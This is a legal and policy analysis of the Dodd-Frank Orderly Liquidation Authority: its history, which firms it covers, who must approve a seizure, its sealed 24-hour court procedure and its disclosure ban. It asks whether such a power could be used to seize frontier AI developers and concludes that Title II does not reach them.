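# The Dodd-Frank Orderly Liquidation Authority as a Model for Seizing AI Developers

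## Why Congress created a way to seize failing financial firms

Title II of the Dodd-Frank Act, the United States' 2010 financial reform law, lets the Secretary of the Treasury put a failing financial company into the hands of a receiver, a person or agency that takes over a firm's property and powers by law. The receiver is usually the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits. If the company's directors refuse to consent, the Secretary must petition a federal court in Washington, which hears the case in secret and has 24 hours to rule. This power, called the Orderly Liquidation Authority, is in sections 5381 to 5394 of title 12 of the US Code.

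Title II matters outside finance because it lets the government take over a very large private company within about a day, with a judge involved but no public warning. A government might want a similar power over a frontier AI developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models) if it judged the developer to be a danger to national security. Congress, however, wrote Title II to stop runs on financial firms, and the law's more unusual features, especially its secrecy, are hard to understand without knowing what a run does to a firm.

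### Runs, bankruptcy and receivership

A bank lends out most of the money that its depositors are free to withdraw, so it can cover withdrawals on an ordinary day but can never pay everyone at once. A depositor who suspects trouble therefore does best to withdraw before the others, even if she thinks the bank is basically sound, because a rush of withdrawals, called a run, could make it fail anyway.

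The urge to run depends on what happens to the people who stay. According to *Too Scared to Use* (Zhang, 2026), in the half century or so before Congress founded the FDIC in 1933, winding up a failed bank took about six years, and depositors got back only a fraction of their money at the end. Depositors who knew this withdrew their money at the first hint of trouble. Roughly nine thousand banks failed in the four years before 1933.

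Firms without depositors can suffer runs too. Investment banks borrow heavily for very short periods against securities they own, and they trade derivatives with other firms, which can demand cash or end the contracts when they get nervous. Before the 2008 crisis, Congress had exempted many of these contracts from the freeze that bankruptcy normally puts on creditors. Merrill points out in *Constitutional Problems Associated with Dodd-Frank Title II*, his 2013 testimony to Congress with a draft article attached, that this gave trading partners a strong incentive to pull out before others did.

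Most American companies that cannot pay their debts go to bankruptcy court. The company usually files the petition itself, and the filing immediately stops creditors from collecting. Under Chapter 7 of the Bankruptcy Code, a trustee then sells the assets and pays the creditors in order of priority. Under Chapter 11, the company keeps its assets and continues operating while it negotiates a plan to restructure its debts, which a judge must confirm. The proceedings are public, and creditors get notice of disputes that affect them, can argue before the judge, and can appeal. The process can take years. An airline can keep flying during that time, but a firm that needs lenders to renew its funding every morning probably can't keep operating, because the public filing makes them stop lending.

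Banks have their own system, which the FDIC runs almost entirely by itself and in secret until the moment of takeover. Merrill describes the usual closure:

1. The bank's regulator sends the FDIC a "failing bank letter", or the FDIC spots the trouble on its own.
2. The FDIC sends a team into the bank to value its assets and debts in confidence, and settles on a strategy, most often a sale to another bank.
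3. It offers an information package to a list of possible buyers. They sign confidentiality agreements and bid through a secure website.
4. FDIC staff recommend the bid that costs the deposit insurance fund least, and the agency's board approves it.
5. The FDIC becomes receiver, typically on a Friday afternoon. Over the weekend its staff secure the building, seize the books and change the locks and the signs.
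6. On Monday morning the bank opens under its new owner, and depositors have their money.

The FDIC has arranged many such sales. Zhang counts 3,520 bank failures since 1933, about 71% of which ended in one. When a bank is too large or complicated to sell quickly, the FDIC can set up a temporary "bridge bank" to keep the business running until it finds a buyer.

Courts review the seizure of a bank only after it happens. The bank typically has 30 days to ask a federal court to dissolve the receivership, and the statutes don't limit which issues the court may consider or how long it may take. Banks almost never sue, because their deposits and assets would have moved elsewhere before a judge could rule. A lawsuit would also publicize the regulators' low opinion of the bank, so a bank that was solvent when seized would probably be insolvent by the time it won. Merrill thinks the right to sue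 still discourages regulators from abusing their power. That seems plausible, but there is little evidence either way because banks so rarely use the right.

### Lehman Brothers and AIG

Before 2010 the FDIC could do all this only to insured banks, as the FDIC Office of Inspector General's *The FDIC’s Orderly Liquidation Authority* notes. It had no such power over investment banks, insurance groups or the holding companies that own banks. When such firms started to fail in 2008, officials could either let them file for bankruptcy or find the money to save them, and in September they did both within days.

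In March 2008 the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, rescued the investment bank Bear Stearns by lending $29 billion to help JPMorgan Chase buy it. Six months later the Federal Reserve refused similar help to Lehman Brothers and, according to Massman's *The Orderly Liquidation Authority* (2014), directed the firm to file for Chapter 11 bankruptcy. The filing set off a panic that spread well beyond Lehman's creditors. But the Federal Reserve gave American International Group (AIG), an insurer with almost $1 trillion in assets, an $85 billion line of credit, part of a package that eventually grew to $182.3 billion. Congress then authorized the Treasury to spend up to $700 billion on troubled financial institutions.

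Hardly anyone defended either the bankruptcy or the rescues. Lehman's bankruptcy destroyed much value and disrupted markets at home and abroad. The rescues put public money behind firms whose owners and managers had kept the profits of the good years, and lenders learned that they need not worry about how a large enough firm behaved. AIG and most of the others did repay with interest, and Zhang cites an official estimate of $31.1 billion for the lifetime cost of the Treasury's program. People were angry more about who had carried the risk than about the final cost.

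People disagree about what Lehman's failure proved. Wallison (2016), a critic of the law, traces Title II in *Title II of Dodd-Frank* to its sponsors' belief that the Lehman filing caused the crisis. Massman raises another possibility, that investors everywhere were marking down mortgage securities at the same time. Orderly handling of a single firm could not have stopped that. If this explanation is closer to the truth, Title II addresses a narrower problem than its sponsors supposed.

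### How a judge came into the statute

The Obama administration first proposed extending bank receivership to other financial firms. Under its July 2009 draft bill, the Treasury Secretary would appoint the receiver after the Federal Reserve Board and the FDIC board had each recommended it by a two-thirds vote. The drafters took this arrangement, nicknamed "three keys", from a 1991 banking law. The seized firm would have 30 days to ask a court for its release, and the bill did not limit what the judge could consider. The House of Representatives passed a bill that largely followed the draft.

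The Senate wanted a court to act before the seizure. Its first bill, from April 2010, kept the three keys and added a panel of three judges in the Delaware bankruptcy court, which LegiScan's *US SB3217* calls the Orderly Liquidation Authority Panel. The judges would decide only whether "substantial evidence" supported the Secretary's finding that the firm was in default or in danger of default. The committee's report explained only that the threshold for using the power should be "very high". Merrill guesses that the drafters chose bankruptcy judges because they can recognize insolvency and have a reputation for independence.

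The Senate bill required court review before a seizure. Courts, unlike regulators, are not used to working in secret, and a public hearing on whether a giant firm was about to fail would start the run that everyone feared. So the bill sealed the petition, gave the panel 24 hours to decide and made disclosure a crime. These features now look the strangest in Title II, and the House bill needed none of them because it did not require court review first.

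On 5 May 2010 the Senate changed the court. The amendment came from Richard Shelby, the senior Republican on the Banking Committee, and Chris Dodd, its Democratic chairman. In the U.S. Senate text it does several things at once:

- It replaces the bankruptcy panel with the US District Court for the District of Columbia.
- It replaces "substantial evidence" with "arbitrary and capricious", a more deferential standard under which a court asks whether an official's decision was reasoned, not whether it was right.
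- It lets the court ask a second question, whether the firm is a "financial company" at all, and sets a floor of 85% of revenue from financial activities.
- It strikes out the words telling the judges to decide within 24 hours, and says instead that the petition succeeds automatically if they have not.

District judges hold office for life under Article III of the Constitution, while bankruptcy judges serve 14-year terms and, in Merrill's view, differ little from agency officials for constitutional purposes. A rushed and secret procedure is easier to defend when such officials conduct it. The amendment assigned the same procedure to an Article III court and gave that court a weaker test to apply. Most of the constitutional objections to Title II stem from this change.

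The amendment passed 93 to 5. The Congressional Record's *Restoring American Financial Stability Act of 2010* (2010) shows Shelby and Dodd giving up the last four minutes of debate before the vote, with Shelby telling the Senate that it had already debated the matter "quite a while this afternoon". The margin is poor evidence that 93 senators wanted a district judge in the process, because the same amendment removed a $50 billion fund for winding up failed firms. Judging by Shaw's *Senate Approves Dodd-Shelby Amendment To End ‘Too Big To Fail’*, the press focused on the fund. Immediately before the vote, the Senate had voted 96 to 1 for a separate amendment against taxpayer bailouts. Twelve days later, John Cornyn of Texas, one of the five opponents, still objected in the Congressional Record (2010) that the bill gave some firms "special treatment outside of the Bankruptcy Code". An amendment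 to change that had failed the week before.

When negotiators from the two chambers met to merge their bills, the House asked on 17 June to remove the court hearing before seizure. The Senate refused without explanation. The House asked again on 23 June and gave way after the Senate refused a second time. The public record does not show who insisted on the hearing, or why. Merrill infers that at least one senator had demanded it in exchange for a vote, because Dodd needed 60 votes to overcome a filibuster and had several doubtful supporters. The Senate passed the final bill by 60 to 39, which is consistent with his theory but does not prove it. President Obama signed the act on 21 July 2010. As enacted, it requires the Secretary to make seven findings and lets the judge review two of them. Merrill has urged Congress to return to the House version.

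The Federal Reserve had used its emergency lending power to rescue Bear Stearns and AIG. The act also barred it from using that power for individual firms outside a broadly available program. A firm in AIG's position was now supposed to go through bankruptcy, or through Title II if bankruptcy looked too dangerous.

### A power nobody has used

No firm had gone into receivership under Title II as of December 2026. Title II came closest to being tested in March 2023, when depositors ran on Silicon Valley Bank. Three of the four largest bank failures in American history, by total assets, happened that year.

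The FDIC took the failed banks into ordinary bank receivership, and the Federal Reserve opened an emergency lending program for the whole banking sector. The FDIC also guaranteed every deposit, including those above the insurance limit, at Silicon Valley Bank and at Signature Bank, which failed two days later. To give the guarantee, officials used the "systemic risk exception", which frees the FDIC from its duty to choose the cheapest way of resolving a bank. Like Title II, the exception requires a two-thirds recommendation from each of the two boards and a decision by the Treasury Secretary in consultation with the President, but it doesn't require a judge's approval. Officials had also used it in 2008 to support a partial guarantee of $306 billion of Citigroup's assets, which never had to pay out (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

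Zhang thinks the 2023 episode exposes two flaws in Title II. It deals with one firm at a time, whereas a panic threatens many at once. Regulators also won't try an untested tool during a panic, when a mistake could put millions of people out of work. Switzerland had a resolution plan ready for Credit Suisse that same spring and chose a bailout instead. Zhang proposes that Congress extend Title II to somewhat smaller firms so that the agencies could practice when less is at stake.

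The episode is weaker evidence against Title II than this suggests. Title II excludes insured banks, which have their own receivership law, so it could have reached only the parent companies. Silicon Valley Bank's parent filed for ordinary Chapter 11 bankruptcy a week after the bank closed. Zhang's point about untested tools is harder to dismiss, and it would apply to any seizure power the government reserves for rare emergencies.

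Title II has also survived repeated attempts to repeal it. Opponents consider it a disguised bailout because the FDIC can borrow from the Treasury to keep a seized firm running. According to Brookings' *What would repeal of Dodd-Frank's resolution rules mean*, the FDIC can borrow up to 10% of the firm's value before the takeover or 90% of its value during it. Repeal was a main provision of the Financial CHOICE Act, a Republican bill that The Daily Signal's *7 Key Provisions to Dodd-Frank Reform Bill* (2016) described approvingly. The House passed a later version in 2017, but the Senate never took it up.

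President Trump ordered a Treasury review of Title II in April 2017. Tarullo, in *The Misguided Proposal to Repeal Title II of Dodd-Frank*, suspected that the order was partly meant to head off a rush to repeal in Congress. The Treasury Department's February report (2018) proposed a new chapter of the Bankruptcy Code for large financial firms, but it kept Title II for what ABA Banking Journal's *Treasury Recommends Key Changes to Orderly Liquidation Process* (2018) called "truly extraordinary cases". The Heritage Foundation's *Treasury Disappoints Again on Dodd-Frank* called this "utterly disappointing". Congress has neither enacted the new chapter nor repealed Title II.

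Republicans had another chance to repeal Title II in 2025, when they held both chambers and passed a large budget law. None of the eight provisions listed in the Senate Banking Committee's *One Big Beautiful Bill* summary changes Title II. Regulators have instead been scaling back preparations for bank failures. In June 2026 the FDIC proposed requiring less failure planning from big banks, according to *FDIC proposes slim resolution plans, lower insurance fees* (Sanneh, 2026). With Democrats taking control of Congress in January 2027, repeal looks unlikely for now.

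## Which firms can be seized and who must agree

Title II applies only to a financial company, and only if it is failing or close to failing. The statute defines both conditions, and together they rule out most firms outside finance, including AI developers. Even for a bank's parent company, two other bodies must recommend seizure before the Treasury Secretary can start the process.

### The definition of a financial company

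Under the definition in the U.S. Code, a financial company is one with a charter under US federal or state law that falls into at least one of four classes:

- bank holding companies, which own or control banks
- nonbank financial companies that the Federal Reserve Board supervises because a panel of regulators, the Financial Stability Oversight Council, has designated them
- companies "predominantly engaged" in activities that the Federal Reserve Board has determined to be financial in nature or incidental to finance
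- subsidiaries of any of these, if the subsidiary is itself predominantly engaged in such activities and is neither an insured bank nor an insurance company

Congress excluded government bodies, the Farm Credit System (a network of farm lenders), the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and foreign companies from Title II. In 2023, Title II could therefore have reached at most Credit Suisse's American companies, not the Swiss parent.

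A bank holding company is eligible for seizure regardless of where its revenue comes from. A company that qualifies only by being "predominantly engaged" in finance must get at least 85% of its revenue from financial activities. Congress told the FDIC to write the detailed rules for this test.

The FDIC's 2013 rule, listed in the eCFR as *Predominantly engaged in activities that are financial or incidental thereto*, gives officials two ways to show that a company meets the 85% threshold. They can use its accounts, if at least 85% of its revenue came from financial activities in either of the last two complete fiscal years. Or they can use "all of the relevant facts and circumstances" to show that the share is 85% or more, which would presumably help when a firm's business has changed since its last accounts.

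Revenue here means the gross revenue of the company and every subsidiary in its consolidated accounts. Profits and assets aren't counted. The FDIC's long list of financial activities covers lending, insurance, securities dealing and investment advice, but also courier services for checks and vouching for digital signatures. Income from a stake in a company outside the consolidated accounts normally counts as financial, unless officials have information that makes this inappropriate.

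### Default or danger of default

The second condition is financial failure. Under the U.S. Code's *Systemic risk determination* section, a company is in default or in danger of default if any one of these is true:

1. Someone has started a bankruptcy case for the company, or likely will promptly.
2. The company has suffered losses, or is likely to, that will use up all or substantially all of its capital, and it has no reasonable prospect of avoiding this.
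3. Its assets are, or are likely to be, less than what it owes.
4. It is, or is likely to be, unable to pay its obligations in the normal course of business, leaving aside those genuinely in dispute.

A firm facing a run would usually meet the inability-to-pay test first, even if its assets exceed its debts. The test that compares assets with debts is harder to apply, because nobody can confidently value mortgage securities in a panic.

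The definition is strict about the kind of trouble a firm must be in, but all four of its conditions let officials act on a forecast. Only the bankruptcy condition limits how far ahead they may look ("promptly"), and Congress never specified how probable an event must be to count as "likely."

### The seven findings

Before seeking a receiver, the Secretary must make seven findings. In the statute's order, they are:

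1. The company is in default or in danger of default.
2. Its failure, and its resolution under the law that would otherwise apply (normally bankruptcy), would have serious adverse effects on US financial stability.
3. No viable private-sector alternative is available to prevent the default.
4. Any effect on the claims of creditors, trading partners, shareholders and other market participants is appropriate, given what the action would do for financial stability.
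5. The receivership would avoid or reduce the harm, taking into account how well it would work, what it would cost the Treasury, and whether it would encourage lenders and shareholders to take excessive risks.
6. A federal regulator has ordered the company to convert all of its convertible debt that is subject to the regulator's order. (Convertible debt of this kind turns into shares, so that the lenders absorb losses.)
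7. The company satisfies the definition of a financial company.

Three of these are mainly questions of fact: whether the company is failing, whether a regulator issued the conversion order, and whether the company meets the definition. A copy of the order would settle the second question, and the company's accounts would usually settle the third. If a company has no convertible debt, the conversion requirement presumably doesn't apply, though the text doesn't cover that case.

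Whether a viable private alternative exists is also partly a factual question, but officials have to judge what counts as "viable." They could reasonably disagree about whether an offer like JPMorgan Chase's for Bear Stearns, which the Federal Reserve supported with lending, is a private alternative.

The other findings are policy judgments. The Secretary has to predict how much damage a bankruptcy would do, decide which losses are "appropriate" for creditors, and weigh the benefits of a seizure against its cost and its effect on future risk-taking. Even with years of data, economists still disagree about the effects of Lehman's bankruptcy. The Secretary would have to predict a bankruptcy's effects in a few days, and no judge would check the prediction. The court may review only whether the company is failing and whether it is a financial company.

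The statute provides that the Secretary "shall" proceed after making all seven findings. An official who doubts that a seizure is wise must therefore express that doubt through one of the findings, most naturally the one on whether receivership would reduce the harm.

### The three keys

The Secretary can make these findings only after receiving a written recommendation, which ordinarily comes from the Federal Reserve Board and the FDIC board. The boards consider whether to make one on their own initiative or at the Secretary's request, and at least two-thirds of the members then serving on each board must approve it. The Secretary then decides in consultation with the President.

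The recommendation must address many of the same points as the Secretary's seven findings, including why bankruptcy is not appropriate. It must also describe how the company's default would affect low-income, minority and underserved communities, which is not among the findings.

The Federal Reserve Board has seven seats. All were filled on 30 September 2026, when seven governors voted on new bank stress tests (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*), so a recommendation would then have needed five votes. The FDIC board has five seats and would need four votes with all of them filled, or two with only three directors serving.

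Congress set different rules for who must agree to seize a broker or an insurer. These rules also apply to a company whose largest US subsidiary, by total assets, is a broker or an insurer.

| Type of firm | Who must approve the recommendation | Whom they must consult |
|---|---|---|
| Most financial companies | Two-thirds of the Federal Reserve Board and two-thirds of the FDIC board | Nobody further |
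| Brokers and dealers in securities | Two-thirds of the Federal Reserve Board and two-thirds of the Securities and Exchange Commission | The FDIC |
| Insurance companies | Two-thirds of the Federal Reserve Board and the Director of the Federal Insurance Office | The FDIC |

The officials who must agree to a seizure are less independent of each other for insurance companies than for other firms. The Federal Insurance Office is part of the Treasury, so the second approval would come from one of the Secretary's own officials. But seizing an insurance company also achieves less, because state law still governs how it is wound up. The FDIC may go to the state court only if the state regulator has not done so within 60 days.

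Congress learns of a seizure only afterwards and cannot stop it. The Secretary must notify congressional leaders and the two banking committees within 24 hours of appointing the receiver. The Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, must later review the decision but cannot stop the seizure either.

### How independent the keys are

Requiring three approvals protects a firm only if the people who must give them can refuse. In 2010 it was reasonable to think that two of the three could, because Congress had barred Presidents from dismissing the heads of many agencies except for cause, such as misconduct. The Supreme Court had upheld such protection in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* in 1935.

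The Court overruled that decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026. It held, six to three, that Congress could not protect members of the Federal Trade Commission in this way, according to Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey's Executor but Preserves the Fed's Independence*. Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Reshapes Independent Agency Removals* (2026) gives the general rule that the President must be able to remove, at will, principal officers who exercise executive power.

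On the same day, the Court treated the Federal Reserve differently, voting five to four in *Trump v. Cook* to leave Governor Lisa Cook in office while her lawsuit continues. Governors serve 14-year terms, and the President may remove them only for cause. President Trump had tried to dismiss Cook over an accusation of mortgage fraud, which she denies. The Court ruled for her because he had not given her sufficient notice and a chance to respond, according to Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Blocks President From Firing Federal Reserve Governor Lisa Cook* (2026).

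That protection is weaker than it sounds. The Court did not decide whether the accusation against Cook amounts to cause, and it suggested in a footnote that the President could try again to remove her with a proper process, according to PBS News' *Lawyers for Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook say White House hearing set up* (2026). The White House set up a committee of inquiry in October. Its hearing date is 14 December, according to EconoTimes' *Lisa Cook Declines Dec. 14 Hearing in White House Removal Inquiry* (2026). Cook has refused to attend, calling the process unfair, as ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026) reported.

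The FDIC's appointed directors have fixed terms but no express protection from dismissal. The other two seats on its board belong to the Comptroller of the Currency and the director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. After *Slaughter*, the President can probably dismiss any of the five, and the Treasury Secretary serves at the President's pleasure. So the President probably controls two of the three parties that must agree to a seizure, and only the Federal Reserve Board has much legal protection if it refuses.

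Dismissals are even more useful to a President who wants a seizure because the required two-thirds is counted only among members "then serving". Suppose three FDIC directors favor a seizure and two oppose it. The vote fails at 60%. If the President dismisses one opponent and leaves the seat empty, the same three votes are 75% of the board and the recommendation passes. At the Federal Reserve, dismissing one of seven governors could change the outcome in the same way, because four votes would then be exactly two-thirds.

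A President would still find it awkward to dismiss a bank regulator during a crisis. The dismissal would be public, and if it came days before a secret petition, it could start the run that the secrecy is meant to prevent. It would be easier to fill the boards with loyal members well in advance.

For a law on AI developers, *Slaughter* matters more than *Cook*, because the exception for the Federal Reserve would be hard to extend to a body with no role in central banking. Congress could create an expert commission and require its consent to a seizure, but the President could probably remove its members at will. DLA Piper (2026) notes that the dissenting justices listed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission among the agencies whose heads the President could now dismiss without cause.

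### Designation by the Financial Stability Oversight Council

Dodd-Frank also created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, which can place a nonbank financial company under Federal Reserve supervision and stricter rules while it is still healthy. This power, called designation, differs from seizure under Title II because the company keeps its owners, managers and property.

The Treasury Secretary chairs the Council, which has ten voting members, mostly the heads of financial regulators. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2025), designating a firm requires two-thirds of them, including the Secretary, to agree that the firm's financial distress or the nature of its activities could threaten US financial stability. They weigh eleven factors, such as how much the firm has borrowed and how much it relies on short-term funding. The firm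 can present evidence at a hearing before the final vote.

A designated company automatically counts as a financial company under Title II. Under the Federal Reserve's rule in the eCFR, a company meets the 85% test for designation if either its revenue or its assets are 85% financial, while Title II's own test is based only on revenue. A company with financial assets but mostly nonfinancial revenue could therefore come under Title II through designation.

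The Council has used this power to designate four companies, AIG, General Electric's finance arm, Prudential and MetLife, all in 2013 and 2014. None is still designated. A court overturned MetLife's designation, and the Council rescinded the other three.

On 25 March 2026 the Council voted unanimously to propose guidance that would make new designations harder. Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) describe it as largely a return to guidance from 2019, which the Council had replaced in 2023. Under the proposal the Council would:

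- look first at risky activities across the market, and consider a single firm only if regulators could not deal with the risk that way
- designate a firm only if the expected benefits justified the costs
- assess how likely the firm was to get into serious financial distress, and not just how bad the distress would be
- normally give the firm or its regulators 180 days to fix the problem before a full review

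It would also raise the level of harm that counts as a threat, from events that could "substantially impair" the financial system's support for the economy to those that could cause "severe damage" to the broader economy.

The Council had apparently not adopted the proposal by early December 2026. On 15 July it heard a summary of the public comments, and the U.S. Treasury (2026) said it "will continue to work toward finalizing the guidance". The official account of its next meeting, *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026), lists votes on a budget and minutes but none on the guidance, so the 2023 version seems to remain in force. The Council has changed its approach with each recent change of administration, so the new version might not last long even if adopted.

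### Why Title II does not reach AI developers

A frontier AI developer earns most of its money by selling access to its models. The following example, which doesn't come from a published proposal, applies the FDIC's revenue test to a hypothetical developer.

Suppose the developer has $50 billion in annual revenue, of which $2 billion, or 4%, comes from financial activities. To reach 85% with the same total revenue, it would need $42.5 billion from financial activities. If it kept its other $48 billion and added a financial business, it would need $272 billion from financial activities, out of a total of $320 billion.

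The developer's financial share could be larger because the eCFR rule counts data processing as financial when the data are "financial, banking or economic". Fees from a bank that uses a model to analyze its loans might therefore qualify. But counting another $10 billion of the same $50 billion in revenue as such fees would raise the share only to 24%.

A laboratory that sells nothing yet may have no revenue except income from investing the money it has raised. The FDIC's rule normally treats income from stakes in unconsolidated companies and funds as financial, so officials who wanted to seize such a laboratory would have a weak argument that it is a financial company.

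A company that finances data centers is a more realistic candidate. Developers and their partners can set up a separate company that borrows, buys buildings or chips, and leases them to the developer. Under the rule, lending is a financial activity, and so is leasing if the initial lease lasts at least 90 days and is "nonoperating", which broadly means that the owner doesn't run or maintain the property. For buildings, the lease must also be expected to repay the owner's full investment and financing costs, counting tax benefits and a limited resale value. A company that only collects rent under such leases could pass the 85% test on its own revenue, though one that ran the data center and sold computing power probably could not.

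Seizing the financing company would give the government much less than seizing the developer. The receiver would take over the loans, the buildings or the chips, and whatever rights the leases gave the owner, but not the developer's models or control of its staff. Officials could seize the financing company only if they found that it was failing and that its failure would seriously harm US financial stability; worry about the developer would not be enough. Such harm is plausible only if banks, insurers or investment funds had lent the financing company a great deal.

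An AI developer could in theory become a financial company by buying an ordinary bank, which would make it a bank holding company whatever its revenue. Other banking law would then force it to give up most of its nonfinancial business, so no developer is likely to try. Designation is also unlikely to work, because the Council can designate only predominantly financial firms, though it may study risks that arise outside finance and discussed AI's effects on labor and capital markets at its July 2026 meeting.

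Even if a developer met the definition of a financial company, the other findings would rule out seizure as long as it could pay its bills. Large losses alone don't put a company in danger of default if investors are willing to keep funding it. Title II's stated purpose in the U.S. Code is to wind up "failing financial companies" that threaten financial stability, and none of the seven findings concerns national security. Title II therefore wouldn't cover a rich and profitable developer whose model could help someone build a weapon, and a seizure law aimed at that danger would need a different trigger. A developer that ran out of money today would most likely file for Chapter 11, like other nonfinancial companies.

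## The sealed petition, the 24-hour limit and the ban on disclosure

Once the Treasury Secretary has made the seven findings, Section 5382 of the U.S. Code allows the takeover to follow within about a day, or sooner if the firm's directors agree. Until the takeover, only the firm, the officials involved and the court are supposed to know about the proceedings.

### From notice to takeover

1. The Secretary notifies the firm and the FDIC. Congress set no minimum time between this notice and the next steps, so the directors might have days to think or only minutes.
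2. The firm's board responds. If it consents or "acquiesces", the Secretary appoints the FDIC as receiver and no judge sees the case.
3. If the board refuses, the Secretary files a sealed petition in the US District Court for the District of Columbia, with all the relevant findings and the recommendation from the two agencies. The 24 hours begin when the court receives it.
4. A judge holds a confidential hearing, where the firm may oppose the petition. Creditors, shareholders and employees get no notice.
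5. The judge rules on the two findings that are open to review. If they survive, the judge immediately authorizes the appointment. If they don't, the judge must immediately explain each reason in writing, and the Secretary may amend the petition and file it again.
6. If the judge has not ruled after 24 hours, the petition succeeds by operation of law. The Secretary appoints the FDIC, which can start work without any further order.
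7. The losing side has 30 days to appeal to the US Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit, and then another 30 days to ask the Supreme Court to take the case. Both courts must expedite the case, but the takeover goes ahead in the meantime, because Congress ruled out any stay or injunction pending appeal.

The automatic grant in step 6 fills a gap in the Senate's first bill, which, as Merrill points out, did not address what would happen if the judges missed the deadline. If Congress had treated silence as a refusal, a slow judge could have left a collapsing firm without a receiver. Under the rule it chose, delay works against the firm, because the government's petition is granted even if the case is too complicated for a judge to decide in a day.

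A judge could get more time only by rejecting the petition, which would require finding a flaw in the Secretary's determination and putting it in writing. If the Secretary then refiled, a new 24-hour period would presumably start, because the period runs from when the court receives the petition.

Congress put no limit on refiling and told the court to write rules that preserve the Secretary's "ongoing opportunity" to refile. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit office, drew the process as a flowchart in *Bankruptcy* (2012). In the flowchart, a rejected petition goes back to the court each time the Secretary refiles, and the firm goes into bankruptcy or another insolvency process if the Secretary gives up. The Secretary can therefore lose several times and still take the firm, which goes into receivership the first time it loses.

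The firm can appeal even if the petition is granted automatically, because its 30 days run from the date the decision is "rendered or deemed rendered". The appeals court would then have no lower-court reasoning to review. The old board brings the appeal, although the receiver has taken over the board's other powers. Section 5382 doesn't provide for the board's legal costs once the FDIC controls the firm's money. It also doesn't set out how a court would put the firm back together if the board won after the FDIC had sold the firm's main businesses.

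### Why a board might consent

Title II protects directors from lawsuits by shareholders and creditors if the directors consent to the receivership in good faith. Directors who fight it get no such protection, and investors may blame them for the delay if the firm loses value in the meantime. Merrill thinks only an "intrepid director" would challenge the executive branch under these conditions.

A firm that consents to the seizure or acquiesces in it can't take its case to the court of appeals. Congress didn't define acquiescence, so a board that fails to answer in time might also lose the right to appeal. Shareholders and creditors can't oppose the petition or appeal in the board's place, so directors who consent give up everyone's chance to have a judge examine the decision to seize the firm.

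The protection covers only the decision to consent, so the FDIC can still seek damages and try to recover pay from the people whose earlier decisions brought the firm down. The directors lose their seats whether or not they consent. Directors who own a lot of stock and think the firm is solvent have a good reason to refuse, since shareholders are last in line to be paid and probably get nothing.

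The government may also get what it wants without filing a petition. Merrill, drawing on the bankruptcy scholar David Skeel, describes Title II as a weapon that officials can hold in reserve while they arrange a merger or a deal with creditors. Directors who accept such a deal never go before a judge. The record would then show a voluntary sale, even if the threat of a petition had forced it.

Under a similar law for AI developers, consent would probably be harder to get. (This is an inference from Title II's incentives, not from a published proposal.) A failing bank's shares may be nearly worthless by the time the Secretary seeks consent, but a profitable developer's shares could be worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Its shareholders would have far more reason to sue directors who consented, so a government that wanted consent would depend heavily on legal protection for those directors.

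### Local Civil Rule 85

Congress gave the district court six months to write rules for these cases. The court issued Local Civil Rule 85 on 19 January 2011, two days before the deadline. Credit Slips' *Dodd-Frank Resolution Authority* (2011), a blog post from the next month, called the rules "skeletal" and criticized them because half the text restated the statute.

The rule's one important addition was that the Secretary had to notify the court, under seal, at least 48 hours before filing a petition. Court officials told GAO they needed the warning because theirs was a smaller court that heard few business cases or large bankruptcies.

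The Treasury and the FDIC objected in letters dated March 2011. They argued that a firm could become insolvent too quickly for the Secretary to give 48 hours' notice. They also worried about Rule 6 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which extends a deadline that falls on a weekend or holiday to the next business day. If the Secretary filed a petition at 6 p.m. on a Friday, the 24 hours would end on Saturday evening, but Rule 6 would move the deadline to Monday evening, after markets had been open all day.

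The court conceded both points on 6 July 2011. The revised rule requires the 48-hour notice only "to the extent feasible", and it excludes Rule 6, so both periods run through weekends and holidays. FDIC and Treasury officials told GAO that the changes resolved their concerns.

The Treasury can prepare its case for weeks before anyone else knows about it. If the Secretary gives the court advance notice, the judge has up to three days to prepare for the ruling, but has the petition only for the last day. Without notice, a petition could arrive on a Saturday, because the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia accepts electronic filings at all hours, although its clerk's office is open only on weekdays from 9 a.m. to 4 p.m. GAO describes no right to advance notice for the firm, which may need the time more than the judge does.

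### What people may not disclose

Anyone who "recklessly discloses" certain facts about a Title II case faces up to five years in prison, a fine of up to $250,000, or both. The U.S. Code lists three such facts:

- that the Secretary has made a determination against the firm
- the Secretary's petition
- that court proceedings are pending

The ban applies to any "person", so it covers the firm's directors and their lawyers, Treasury officials, court staff, and probably a journalist who hears of the case from one of them. Prosecutors need to prove only recklessness, which usually means consciously ignoring a serious risk. An executive who discusses the petition on a crowded train might meet that standard.

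Congress wrote no exceptions into the ban on disclosure. A court would surely let the firm talk to its own lawyers, since the firm has a right to oppose the petition, but other conversations are riskier. If the directors told a potential buyer that the firm had one day left, they would be disclosing the Secretary's determination, even though Title II is supposed to prefer a private rescue.

The ban on disclosure also has no end date. It is probably meant to keep the petition secret until the FDIC takes over, when the seizure becomes public anyway. Read literally, though, it also applies afterwards. If the judge rejected the petition and the Secretary gave up, the firm could never tell its shareholders that the government had tried to seize it and lost.

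In other ways the ban is narrow. It covers the Secretary's determination but not the earlier recommendation by the Federal Reserve and the FDIC, so anyone who leaked those votes would have to be prosecuted under another law. It also doesn't stop the firm from filing for bankruptcy, because the Bankruptcy Code applies until the Secretary appoints a receiver. A board that wanted to fight publicly could file for Chapter 11 without mentioning the Secretary. Appointing a receiver would then end the bankruptcy case, but the public filing could have started a run by then.

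### The First Amendment argument

No court has ruled on whether the ban on disclosure violates the First Amendment. Eleven state attorneys general challenged Title II, but they relied on due process, Article III and the Bankruptcy Clause, according to *Dodd-Frank orderly liquidation authority* (Merrill, 2014). A ruling would most likely come from a prosecution in which the defendant argued that the ban is void.

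The first argument against the ban is that it restricts speech because of its content. A director may tell a reporter that business is bad but not that the Secretary has filed a petition. Courts normally apply "strict scrutiny" to such a law, under which the government must show a compelling interest and restrict no more speech than that interest requires.

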